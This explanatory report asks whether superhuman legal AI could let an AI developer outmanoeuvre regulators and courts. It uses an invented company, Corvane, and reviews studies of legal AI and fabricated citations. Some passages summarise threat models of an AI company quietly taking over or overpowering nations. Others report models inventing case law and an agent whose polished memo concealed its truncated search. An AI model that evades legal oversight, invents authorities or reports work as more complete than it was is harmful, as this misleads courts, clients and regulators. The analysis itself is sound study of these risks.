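# Whether superhuman legal AI gives a decisive edge when governments and courts also use AI

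## Legal contests and what a decisive edge would be

Superhuman legal AI is a hypothetical system that does legal research, drafting and argument better and far faster than the best human legal team. A company or state that had one first might win so often that no opponent, including its own regulator, could hold it to the law. The usual reply is that law is a contest between two sides in front of a judge, so the advantage disappears once the other side and the judge have similar tools.

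The definition sets a high bar. In July 2025 the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 the briefs from a case he had argued at the US Supreme Court and asked it the justices' real questions. He concluded that a robot lawyer would be an "above-average" advocate there, which is still short of the best. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) repeated the exercise on another case and got similarly impressive answers, but the model also accepted a made-up holding in one question and reasoned from it. Current systems are already much faster than people. In 18 minutes an AI agent searched a docket of 88,800 public comments and wrote a memo on how well a federal agency had answered them, although it looked at only the top ten results of each search.

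A superhuman legal AI could work in any legal contest, a proceeding where opposed parties try to influence a decision-maker. Examples include lawsuits, appeals, the making of a regulation, and negotiations under threat of suit. AI developers and the US government already oppose each other in such contests, as in *Anthropic v. Department of War*. An invented dispute is easier to follow from start to finish than a real one.

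### Corvane and the sixty-day rule

Corvane is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. A federal agency, the Model Safety Office, wants every frontier developer to hand over its safety tests and then wait sixty days before releasing a model.

The agency needs a statute from Congress that gives it authority over the subject. It then publishes a proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, with its reasons, data and legal basis, and anyone may comment. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) puts the usual comment period at 30 to 60 days. The Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how agencies act, doesn't set a length, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), though an executive order recommends at least 60 days. White House staff review an important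 rule before the agency proposes it and again before it becomes final.

Corvane gains nothing by sending ten thousand comments that all make the same complaint, because the agency is not allowed to decide by counting them. The agency must base its decision on the record, which is the collected comments, data and expert opinion, and respond to the major criticisms in the final rule. A single strong comment may persuade the agency to change the rule. If the agency dismisses it without answering, Corvane can point out the omission in court. The final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 for a major one. In an emergency, the agency can skip the proposal and comments if it can show "good cause".

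Corvane now sues. It can argue that the rule is unconstitutional, that it exceeds the agency's authority, that the agency skipped a required step, or that the rule is "arbitrary, capricious, or an abuse of discretion", which in practice means badly reasoned. Most challenges to federal agencies can go to a court of appeals, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, though some must start in an ordinary trial court. In a court of appeals, three judges drawn at random read the agency's record and take no new evidence. The federal appeals courts decide more than 80 percent of their cases on the written briefs alone, so good drafting matters a great deal. If Corvane wins, the court sets aside all or part of the rule and usually sends it back to the agency, which can fix the fault and issue the rule again. Corvane may then have gained only time.

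Suppose instead that the rule survives, and Corvane releases its model on day twenty. The government files a complaint in a federal district court. The complaint sets out what Corvane did, why it was unlawful and what the court should order. The government wants an injunction, an order to withdraw the model. In an emergency the judge can grant a temporary one within hours, without hearing from Corvane, but it lapses after 14 days at most. A preliminary injunction requires notice to Corvane and can last until the end of a trial.

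Corvane has 21 days to answer. The government has 60 or 90 days when it is the defendant, according to U.S. Courts. Before answering, Corvane can move to dismiss, arguing for example that the court has no jurisdiction or that the complaint describes nothing the law forbids. If that fails, the two sides enter discovery, in which they exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, by arguing that the facts are not in real dispute and the law clearly favours it. The overwhelming majority of civil cases end before trial, through a judge's order or a settlement. At trial, the government would have to show that its account is more likely true than not.

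The loser can appeal, but an appeals court will generally overturn findings of fact only if they were "clearly erroneous". The courts of appeals handle more than 50,000 cases a year and the Supreme Court hears fewer than 100, so appeals court decisions are nearly always final. They also bind the lower courts in the same region.

An AI that drafts in minutes speeds up only Corvane's part of the process. The comment period still runs for weeks, and the judge still has to read the filings.

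### What the client wanted

*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) distinguishes the outputs lawyers produce, such as briefs, motions and contracts, from the outcomes clients want, such as a resolved dispute, a closed deal or a protected right. Corvane's brief against the sixty-day rule is an output, and the outcome Corvane wants is to have a model on sale two months earlier.

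Nearly every test of legal AI measures outputs, but better outputs are neither enough nor necessary to get a better outcome. Corvane may file an excellent brief and still lose because the statute plainly authorises the rule. Lawyers use "the merits" to mean a case's strength in law and fact, apart from how well anyone argues it. Corvane may also get what it wants without a better argument, by making the fight expensive. Curl and colleagues cite a basic premise of litigation economics, that the side facing higher costs settles on worse terms. They describe lawyers who hide the useful pages of a discovery response among huge numbers of irrelevant ones. An agency with a small legal staff might settle with Corvane because it cannot keep up with the paperwork, whatever it thinks of the arguments.

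### An edge, a decisive edge and a lasting gain

People who worry about legal AI often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that its holder would win more often, that nobody could stop it, and that its gains would last.

A *legal edge* is a better chance of a favourable outcome than the merits would give against an evenly matched opponent. Szmer, Songer and Bowie (2016), in *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, combined case data with interviews of more than 60 appeals judges. They found that frequent litigants hire better lawyers, and that those lawyers add to their success independently of other advantages. The US government had the largest advantage. Its advocates at oral argument had appeared in an average of 56.6 earlier federal appeals, compared with 10.6 for those representing large international corporations. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time* also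 found that the government dominated its opponents in these courts from 1925 to 1988. Corvane would therefore start at a disadvantage against the government.

Raw win rates exaggerate the edge of strong litigants, because they choose their cases. Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) cites figures showing that the Solicitor General, the government's chief appellate lawyer, took only about a tenth of the government's appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents took nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70 percent of the appeals it brought, partly through skill and partly because it did not appeal weak cases.

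A *decisive edge* is a legal edge so large that the other side, even if it is a government, cannot stop the holder from getting what they want. A legal edge can fall far short of this. The government had experienced lawyers, a good reputation with the judges and its choice of which cases to appeal, but it still lost about three in ten of those appeals.

A *lasting gain* is a legal result that stays in force after rivals have caught up in AI capability. Galanter's essay describes how repeat players, parties who expect to be in court often, "can play for rules as well as immediate gains". They settle cases that might set a bad precedent, even at some cost, and fight those likely to set a good one. An exemption that Corvane negotiates for a single model is worth little once the next model is ready. But if Corvane persuades a court of appeals that the statute does not cover testing before release,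 every district court in that region must follow the ruling, whichever company has the best AI by then. One such ruling could matter more than fifty ordinary wins, and a company with only a slight edge might get it.

### Why law differs from world domination

The idea of a decisive edge comes from the literature on AI risk. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what counts as decisive depends on the holder's situation, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Bostrom's definition covers power of every kind, including weapons, whereas a legal advantage works only through institutions that other people run. When Corvane wins an injunction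 against the agency, officials obey it because they accept the court's authority.

Corvane's opponent also writes the rules and employs the people who enforce them. The essay *Can we rely on law* explains that a state can send disputes about AI to a specialised tribunal, require a licence for whole classes of activity, amend a rule that has failed, and reserve the strongest models for its own drafters. Even if Corvane beat the agency's lawyers in every court in the country, the state could still defeat it by passing a short statute.

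But the state is made up of separate institutions. The agency cannot overrule the court, and Congress may be divided or slow. A company facing four institutions that disagree has more room to maneuver than one facing a single opponent that can change the rules at will. If a government holds the best legal AI, it already has the enforcers, and those most at risk are its own citizens and the courts meant to restrain it.

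### The links in the argument

Getting from better AI to a decisive edge with lasting gains takes six steps:

1. The AI does better legal work than strong human lawyers do.
2. Better work raises the odds of winning, even against an opponent who responds in kind.
3. The judge or official responds to the quality of the argument and does not simply follow the merits or a prior view.
4. The holder has a lead over the government, meaning that the AI it can actually use is some months ahead of the AI the government's lawyers can use.
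5. What the holder wins during those months stays in force afterwards.
6. The gains survive the state's response, whether that is a new statute, a rewritten rule or a decision to take its business elsewhere.

A legal edge alone requires only the first four steps, while the stronger conclusion requires all six and is therefore less likely to hold. If each step had an 80 percent chance of holding and the steps were independent, all six would hold about 26 percent of the time. But the steps are not independent, because a large enough lead would make several of them more likely at once, and the case for alarm assumes a lead of that size.

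Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations* gives the best short version of that case. The top AI companies have stayed within a few months of one another. Once AI does most of the work of improving AI, a lead of a few months may mean a vast difference in ability, and the leader could keep its best model to itself. The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes the extreme case, in which a chief executive becomes in effect a dictator. Both pieces are about power in general, while *Can we rely on law* describes the legal mechanism. A regulated company usually has to earn money and then spend it on lawyers, but an AI developer's product can produce elite legal arguments directly. The regulator drafts slowly and in public while the company adapts in private, and the company may need to succeed only once. A bill drafted with the best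 model of 2027 could come into force three months later, when newer models have already found its loopholes.

However, Curl and colleagues argue that the value of legal work is mostly relative, because a litigant needs better lawyers than the other side has. When both sides become more productive, they enter an arms race in which each must do more and better work to get the result it would have got anyway. Their argument is meant to explain why AI may not lower legal bills, but it applies equally to power. If Corvane and the agency both have superhuman counsel, Corvane is roughly back where it began.

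These arguments contradict each other less than they seem to, because Curl and colleagues describe both parties improving, while Planned Obsolescence describes one company getting ahead of everyone else. One remedy in the latter essay is to make AI companies sell any model they use internally. That would give the agency's lawyers the same tools as Corvane's, provided the agency bought them and its lawyers learned to use them.

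## How well AI does legal research, drafting and argument

The argument for a decisive edge first assumes that AI does better legal work than strong human lawyers. It already does on some tasks, mostly those that involve searching a lot of text. On others it beats average or rushed lawyers, but not clearly the best ones. The lawyers in these comparisons had from three minutes to six months to do the work, which affects how good the AI looks.

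### Searching statutes and dockets

In 2010 the Supreme Court held in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* that Congress had protected the members of an accounting board too strongly from removal. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented. To show how far the ruling might reach, he attached a 43-page appendix of other federal offices whose heads could be fired only for cause. His staff searched more than 60,000 pages of the U.S. Code, which presumably took days. Ho and Martin gave the same task to the Statutory Research Assistant, or STARA, a system from Stanford's RegLab. In under an hour it found 93 percent of the offices on Breyer's list and at least eight more that plausibly met his criteria. One was the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose protection the Court struck down about a decade later. Breyer's list may have been in the training data of STARA's language model, but that wouldn't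 explain how STARA found offices he had missed.

Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025) designed STARA for "statutory surveys", which are lists of every provision on a subject. It splits a legal code into provisions and attaches the definitions and cross-references needed to understand each one. A keyword filter can discard provisions that look irrelevant, and a language model then decides whether each remaining provision fits the subject. A competent lawyer could make any one of these decisions, but not tens of thousands in an afternoon. RegLab's *STARA Datasets* lists 10,954 duties to report to Congress, more than 5,000 of which were previously undocumented. Corvane could use such a tool to list every other statute that the Model Safety Office's reading of its powers would affect.

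A harder test used unemployment insurance, where each state has its own rules. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend over six months compiling them into tables. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested STARA on 1,647 yes-or-no questions based on that compilation, and it matched the lawyers' answers 83 percent of the time. The researchers then checked the 181 cases in which STARA had reported a provision and the lawyers had not. The lawyers had missed a real provision in 135 of them, and counting those answers as correct raised STARA's accuracy to 92 percent. Many of the missed provisions concerned when a state may let people keep overpaid benefits. STARA also missed 69 provisions that the lawyers had found, sometimes because its keyword filter discarded unusual wording and sometimes because the rule was in a regulation, which it did not search. Ho helped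 build STARA and took part in both tests, but anyone can look up the provisions it found.

Ho and Martin used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to search a rulemaking docket, which is messier than a legal code. The 18-minute search covered 88,800 comments on a White House council's decision to rescind its environmental review regulations. Fable 5 worked as an agent. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Agents in Law* that agents add planning, memory and tools to a language model, which helps with long jobs that a model alone handles badly. Fable 5 devised its own searches, parsed more than 500,000 words of comments and wrote a memo with quotations and precise citations. It assessed whether the council had answered objections about its legal authority and about people who had relied on the old rules.

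The agent apparently stopped at ten results per search to save money. As Ho and Martin point out, it might search for "law professors" but not "Sierra Club" and miss an issue that only the Sierra Club had raised. A reader of the polished memo would not know that anything was missing. This could hurt Corvane, whose best ground for a lawsuit may be an objection that an agency failed to answer. But the limit seems to have been the budget, not the model's ability. A frontier developer with its own model and plenty of computing power could have it read every comment, while a small agency office might not be able to afford that.

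### Answering legal questions

The benchmarking company Vals AI compared four AI products with practising lawyers on 200 research questions typical of private practice. The products were Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT, according to Vals AI's *Industry Reports*. The lawyers averaged 71 percent for accuracy and the products 79 to 81 percent, according to scores reproduced by Xira. Scott (2025), in *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*, reports that the lawyers still did better on questions that needed deeper nuance. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* describes a Vals study from eight months earlier in which lawyers did better than AI at editing contracts and searching company filings. The two studies tested different tasks, so they don't show that AI overtook lawyers in between.

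*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful comparison of AI and human legal advice. Sixteen contract law professors from fourteen US law schools wrote questions that first-year students might ask in office hours, and the researchers selected 40. Each professor answered ten that they had not written. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, both Google products, answered all 40. NotebookLM works from documents the user supplies, in this case the casebook. The professors then compared pairs of anonymous answers 2,918 times, choosing the one they would rather give a student.

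Law professors preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's about 75 percent of the time. They flagged 3.5 percent of the AI's answers as likely to mislead or hinder a student, compared with 12 percent of the professors' answers overall and nearly 40 percent of one professor's. The AI did almost as well on hypothetical cases, where a student has to apply the law to new facts, as on questions about what a case or statute said. The professors tended to prefer longer answers, but length and other stylistic features explained only part of the AI's advantage.

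However, the professors were told to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to do no research, so the study compares AI with experts' quick, unresearched answers. Even so, one professor did slightly better than Gemini in head-to-head comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant. Salinas and colleagues later used another AI model to judge newer systems, after checking that it could predict the professors' choices. That model ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and rated every system above the professors on average.

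Public defenders rated NotebookLM much less favorably. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders gave it 100 queries, with a small set of relevant briefs as its source material, and found problems in 66 percent of the answers. Answers often failed to deal with the nuances of the legal context. Both results can be true because the professors chose the better of two short answers, while the defenders looked for anything wrong with an answer they might use in a client's case.

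### Drafting with a lawyer in charge

Lawyers usually work with AI and edit what it produces, so several researchers have tested people and AI working together. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial, in which law students did realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

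Quality rose more with the next generation of tools. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) compared three groups of students, who used no AI, OpenAI's o1-preview, or Vincent AI, a legal product that searches for sources before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. According to LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), the trial had 127 students and six assignments. On four assignments, o1-preview raised quality by about 10 to 28 percent and Vincent AI by 8 to 15 percent. Most of the gain came from clearer, better organised and more professional writing, but o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments.

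The gains were mostly in litigation work, such as persuasive letters and analyses of complaints. Quality did not improve on the one transactional task, drafting a non-disclosure agreement. That result may be specific to the task and not apply to contracts in general. LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a test in which AI tools working alone did at least as well as lawyers on identical drafting tasks.

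In 2026 Schwarcz and three Minnesota colleagues published a trial of Gemini 2.5 Pro with about 100 students. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the design. Students had up to 75 minutes to turn five sources into a memo on an unfamiliar rule, and half of them used AI. All of them then answered questions about the rule and wrote a second memo applying it to a client's problem, both without AI. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with AI. University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that AI improved the first memo by 50 to 70 percent. Students who had used AI for the first memo also wrote better second memos at the stage when nobody had AI. The researchers had expected early AI use to weaken students' understanding, but it did not.

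When participants revised memos with AI, by contrast, weak memos generally improved, while strong ones often got worse. If this holds for practising lawyers, a tool that everyone has will narrow the gap between good and mediocre legal teams. That could also reduce the US government's advantage in the appeals courts, which comes partly from having more experienced advocates. But the participants were students working under heavy time pressure, with a model that is now well out of date. An experienced lawyer with more time could reject bad suggestions.

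AI can also help people check legal work. A court may grant a default judgment when a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, so there is often nobody to point out mistakes. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend about four minutes checking each debt case against more than a dozen requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases where the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4 percent had major defects that should have prevented it. They then asked 66 law students to review cases, some with an AI assistant that linked each recommendation to passages in the filings. Students with the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster on the average requirement. The largest gains came where a reviewer had to search many pages.

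### Short tests and whole assignments

LegalBench, the best-known benchmark in the field, contains 162 tasks and was published by Neel Guha and colleagues in 2023. Most tasks require a short answer that researchers can check against a key. A model might have to identify whether evidence is hearsay, what type of clause a contract contains, or which legal issue a person's question raises. The tasks cover recalling rules, applying them, interpreting text and recognising how an argument works. Ho and Martin report that the best model now gets nearly 89 percent right.

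The 89 percent score does not mean that the model could do that share of a lawyer's job, let alone win that share of cases. The benchmark usually supplies the relevant text, which a lawyer would have to find. It does not test whether a model can get facts out of a reluctant witness, decide which of five arguments to drop, or respond when an opponent changes position. The average also does not show which tasks the model fails. Some of the remaining 11 points may come from mistakes in the answer key or questions with more than one defensible answer, so the last few points are hard to interpret.

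Scores look far worse on longer assignments. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026, with more than 1,200 tasks from 24 areas of practice. In each task, an agent must produce work that is ready for a lawyer's review. Frontier models completed fewer than 10 percent of the tasks, according to *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026).

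That number reflects strict scoring, because a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every requirement. The benchmark has about 75,000 grading criteria, or roughly 62 per task. A model with a 96 percent chance of meeting each one independently would complete only about 8 percent of tasks. A failing draft might therefore be nearly right, but a single error can matter a great deal in litigation. If Corvane's petition meets 61 requirements but misses the filing deadline, the court can throw it out. The scores predate the newest models, which may well do better.

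### Oral argument

In Unikowsky's experiment with *Williams v. Reed*, Claude gave many plausible answers but sometimes missed the point of a justice's question, and Unikowsky had to edit the audio substantially. Justice Elena Kagan later said that Claude did an "exceptional job" on a difficult issue about the right to confront witnesses.

Ho and Martin tested a model on questions from the hearing in *TikTok v. Garland*, in which TikTok challenged the law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. One question required the government's lawyer, Daniel Tenny, to distinguish *Lamont*, a precedent on Americans' right to receive speech from abroad. The model's first response included arguments that Tenny developed only after Judge Sri Srinivasan had pressed him. This is impressive, but the hearing was public and may be in a newer model's training data. A case that has not yet been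 argued would be a cleaner test.

The made-up holding that the model accepted concerned *Holder*, a case on how far courts should defer to Congress and the president about national security threats. A good advocate would have politely corrected the judge. In Corvane's case, accepting a wrong account of *Holder* could concede the point on which the whole appeal depends.

AI may be more useful before the hearing. The former acting solicitor general Neal Katyal prepared for *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the case about the president's tariffs, with a system based on Harvey's software. According to TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric*, developers trained it on every question the justices had asked in 25 years. Katyal said it predicted one of Justice Amy Coney Barrett's questions "almost verbatim" and found a line of argument that won over Chief Justice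 John Roberts. The blog suggests he may have overstated the AI's role. A system that generates hundreds of questions will get some right, so the successes are weak evidence without a count of the failures. Katyal was also one of the most experienced advocates at the Court, and his opponents could have prepared the same way.

When Ho and Martin had a model write questions for the *TikTok* judges, a conference audience could not agree on which of two questions came from a human. But the model's questions covered each issue about as much as the briefs did, whereas judges often ask about what the parties avoided. Predicting the obvious questions is useful, but an advocate is more likely to get into trouble with questions about the avoided issues. Federal appeals judges also decide most cases on the briefs alone, so even a brilliant oral advocate would often have no hearing.

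### The product matters as well as the model

Many lawyers use AI through Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two large legal research services. Afane and colleagues put the unemployment insurance questions to both companies' tools for comparing state laws. The results below are from before the researchers corrected the government lawyers' answers. The researchers later checked all of STARA's errors but only a sample of the other tools' errors, so STARA's 92 percent is not comparable with these figures.

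| System | Accuracy | Share of its "yes" answers that were right | Share of true "yes" cases it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Westlaw's tool and Lexis+ AI both make legal research faster, but they make opposite errors. Westlaw's tool answered "yes" so often that it did barely better than answering "yes" every time. It often mistook a provision on a related subject for the answer, so a lawyer who relied on its list would cite laws that do not apply. Lexis+ AI missed most of the laws it should have found, which a lawyer relying on it would then overlook.

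Much of this seems to come from the products' design. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the context from their questions. When they repeated 24 questions on Lexis+ AI, asking about three states at a time instead of all fifty, half the answers changed and accuracy rose from 66 to 83 percent.

General frontier models have also beaten these tools in direct comparisons. When researchers asked for every federal crime in the U.S. Code, Westlaw's tool found less than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research and invented 121. In August 2026, Ho and Martin asked Westlaw's tool and Claude Fable 5 to compare state open meeting laws. Westlaw's tool analysed a law on municipal pensions for Pennsylvania and gave no answer for Tennessee. Fable 5 made mistakes, but it was substantially more complete and accurate on at least seven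 of ten states.

Specialised legal tools are not always worse than general models. In the Vals research test, the legal products and ChatGPT had the same average accuracy. In the student trial, Vincent AI produced three hallucinations, compared with eleven for o1-preview. STARA is also a specialised tool. But access to legal sources does not guarantee better answers. In the professors' study, NotebookLM with the casebook did slightly worse than plain Gemini. Performance seems to depend on whether the product lets a strong model read enough of the right material and understand the full question.

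Buyers have trouble finding out how well legal AI tools perform. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* reported that all the market leaders were missing from the Vals comparison. The release date of the best public model is therefore a poor guide to what a legal team can do. If Corvane's lawyers use its newest agent while the Model Safety Office has only a weak research tool, the gap between them could be large even with a recent model inside that tool.

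### Where "superhuman" fits

AI is already superhuman in speed, and also in coverage when its operators let it read everything. No legal team could check each provision of the U.S. Code in an hour. AI can also apply clear rules more consistently than people. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) found that GPT-5 made no errors on a choice-of-law test where federal judges had made mistakes, though Posner doubts that such rigid rule-following makes a better judge.

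These abilities matter most when the other side has little time or staff. An opponent with a system like STARA can survey fifty states, which an agency with three lawyers and thirty days cannot do. But none of the experiments shows AI outperforming the best lawyers when those lawyers have weeks to prepare. The professors had three minutes and the students had about an hour. Unikowsky, who did have time to prepare, thought Claude was above average but not the best.

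Testing for superhuman quality is difficult because experts disagree about what good legal work is. In the study by Salinas and colleagues, two professors comparing the same pair of answers to a hypothetical, one by Gemini and one by a colleague, agreed on the better one about 65 percent of the time. If each had picked Gemini at random 74 percent of the time, its actual win rate on hypotheticals, they would have agreed about 62 percent of the time. By this rough measure, the professors shared little beyond a general preference for the AI's answers. They agreed more often on policy questions, at 77 percent.

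People can disagree even on simple checks. The law students who prepared the answer key for Worledge and colleagues agreed only 88 percent of the time on whether a debt case properly documented the last payment and met the filing deadline. Professional graders also make mistakes. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that a check of the law exams on which a professor's grade and a model's differed most found errors by both.

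An expert's answer key can therefore hide the ability a test is meant to measure. Under the Labor Department's key, STARA lost points for 135 provisions that it had found and the lawyers had missed. The researchers could correct this by checking whether the statutes contained those provisions, but the quality of a brief can't be checked that way. If an AI wrote a better argument than any human could, experts might still mark it down because it was unfamiliar, and no text would prove them wrong. A court's ruling would not settle the matter either, because the better brief can lose when the other side has a stronger case.

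## Invented citations and how courts punish them

A brief can also fail because it cites law that doesn't exist. Lawyers support an argument by citing earlier decisions that accepted it, and language models sometimes make those decisions up. A fabricated citation is a case, quotation or statute that an AI invented and someone filed as real. Courts around the world have dealt with fabricated citations in more than 2,300 cases. Because of this risk, a lawyer who can draft a brief in minutes still needs time to check its citations before filing it.

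### How an invented case reaches a judge

Suppose one of Corvane's lawyers asks a chatbot for appeals court decisions that stopped an agency from delaying a product's release. The model writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Citations follow a strict pattern of party names, volume, law report, page, court and year, so the model can write one that looks right without looking anything up. The most likely continuation is usually the real citation when a case is famous enough to appear thousands of times in the training data, but the model may invent a plausible name and number for an obscure case.

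A model asked for a supporting case could answer that it knows of none, but training discourages this. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites an explanation by Kalai and colleagues that when a test scores only accuracy, a model that always guesses beats one that admits doubt. In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn* (Bush, 2026), a federal appeals court quoted earlier rulings that AI is more likely to invent a case when little or no real authority supports the point. Litigants with weak arguments are therefore the most likely to be given fake cases.

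Demir measured the tendency with CaseHOLD, a test in which a model reads a passage from a court opinion and picks which of five holdings the cited case stands for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the correct answer. Six language models picked a holding in 38 to 86 percent of those questions. Most of the six were small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest models would probably do better. Four "decision models", which return a probability for each option and write no text, picked a holding in 30 to 61 percent of the same questions. Jev had the lowest rate, 30 percent, but it also rejected the right holding in 26 percent of the questions that had one.

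Many legal products use retrieval to try to prevent invented citations. They search a database of real cases and give the model the passages they find, so that it can copy citations from them. This makes invented cases rarer, but the search may return a case on a related subject rather than the one at issue, and the model may misread a real case or rely on one that a later court overruled.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) reports the first systematic test of these legal research tools, using more than 200 legal queries. The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of the queries. Westlaw's tool was accurate 42 percent of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools. The researchers counted any incorrect information as a hallucination, as well as any false claim that a source supported a point, so a rate of 33 percent does not mean that a third of the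 cited cases were invented.

Newer tests distinguish invented citations from real ones that don't support the claim. For *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave 92 drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They looked up more than 8,000 citations and counted one as false if the case did not exist or the name and number belonged to different cases. The rate of false citations fell from about 25 percent for early models to 1.23 percent for a GPT-4o release in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models, which produced 5,140 citations to Colombian legal provisions. Of these, 1.6 percent cited provisions that did not exist, while 45.2 percent cited real provisions that did not support the claim. The best model, GPT-5.4,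 got 90.3 percent right. Models now seem to misuse real law far more often than they invent it, although the Colombian result may not apply to American case law.

A false citation in a draft looks just like the real ones around it. A busy lawyer signs and files the brief. The opposing lawyers may look up the case and find nothing, or find an unrelated case at that page. If they don't, a judge or law clerk may. If nobody does, the false citation can end up in a ruling, and invented citations have been documented in judges' own orders.

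The first prominent example was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, in which two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and found that they had acted in bad faith, partly because they later made misleading statements to the court. He attached one of the fake cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the full text of *Varghese* into their databases, with links to the other fake cases it cited, but removed it within days.

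### How often courts catch it

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the main list of such cases. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on material an AI had invented, and a few in which the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. It leaves out accusations that no court accepted, and it can't include inventions that nobody noticed. An entry may record only a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions.

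On 10 October 2026 the list had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found that 885 of the US cases involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers. The cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by mid-October 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a worldwide total of 2,334 by 23 November.

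New cases seem to be slowing. Charlotin has logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by late November. He told Robert that better models and tools are the main reason. In June, before most of this decline was visible, Liu and colleagues reported steady growth. The decline will shrink somewhat as Charlotin adds older decisions. In October Demir counted 1,264 cases from 2026, and by November the first three quarters alone came to 1,273.

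The errors may also be getting harder to spot. In 933 of the 2,203 cases on the list when Demir checked it, someone had cited a real authority for something it did not support. In February the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A simple database search will catch a fake case but not the misuse of a real one.

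Even 2,334 cases is a small fraction of all court cases. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares an earlier count of 955 American cases with the roughly 40 million filed in the country since January 2023, or about one in 41,000. But this rate is a poor measure of how reliable legal AI is, because most of those 40 million cases may have involved no AI.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn studied 114 US cases on Charlotin's list that involved lawyers, with rulings up to October 2025. About 90 percent of the firms and offices responsible were solo practices or firms of at most 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side filed the material in 56 percent of the cases and the defendant's side in 31 percent. The AI tool was named in only 34 cases, of which 18 involved ChatGPT and six involved Westlaw's AI tools.

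The 90 percent figure does not show that small firms are more careless, because most American law practices are small. Showing that would require the rate of invented citations per AI-assisted filing, which nobody has. Large firms also appear in the data, including K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, which each have more than a thousand lawyers. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that prominent firms were still filing invented material in April 2026, and Justice Department lawyers have done it too.

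### What a lawyer promises by signing

A sanction is a penalty that a court imposes for misconduct in a case, such as a fine, an order to pay the other side's legal fees, or dismissal. Federal trial courts usually base sanctions on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under the rule, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer who cites a case without looking it up has not made a reasonable inquiry, whether or not they meant to deceive anyone.

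Lawyers also owe the court a duty of candour, which forbids them from making false statements of law. A state bar can discipline a lawyer who breaches it, separately from any penalty the judge imposes. Some states are now making the duty to check citations explicit. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules so that filings must verify that the authorities exist and that the citations are accurate. Demir reports similar proposals in California and Texas.

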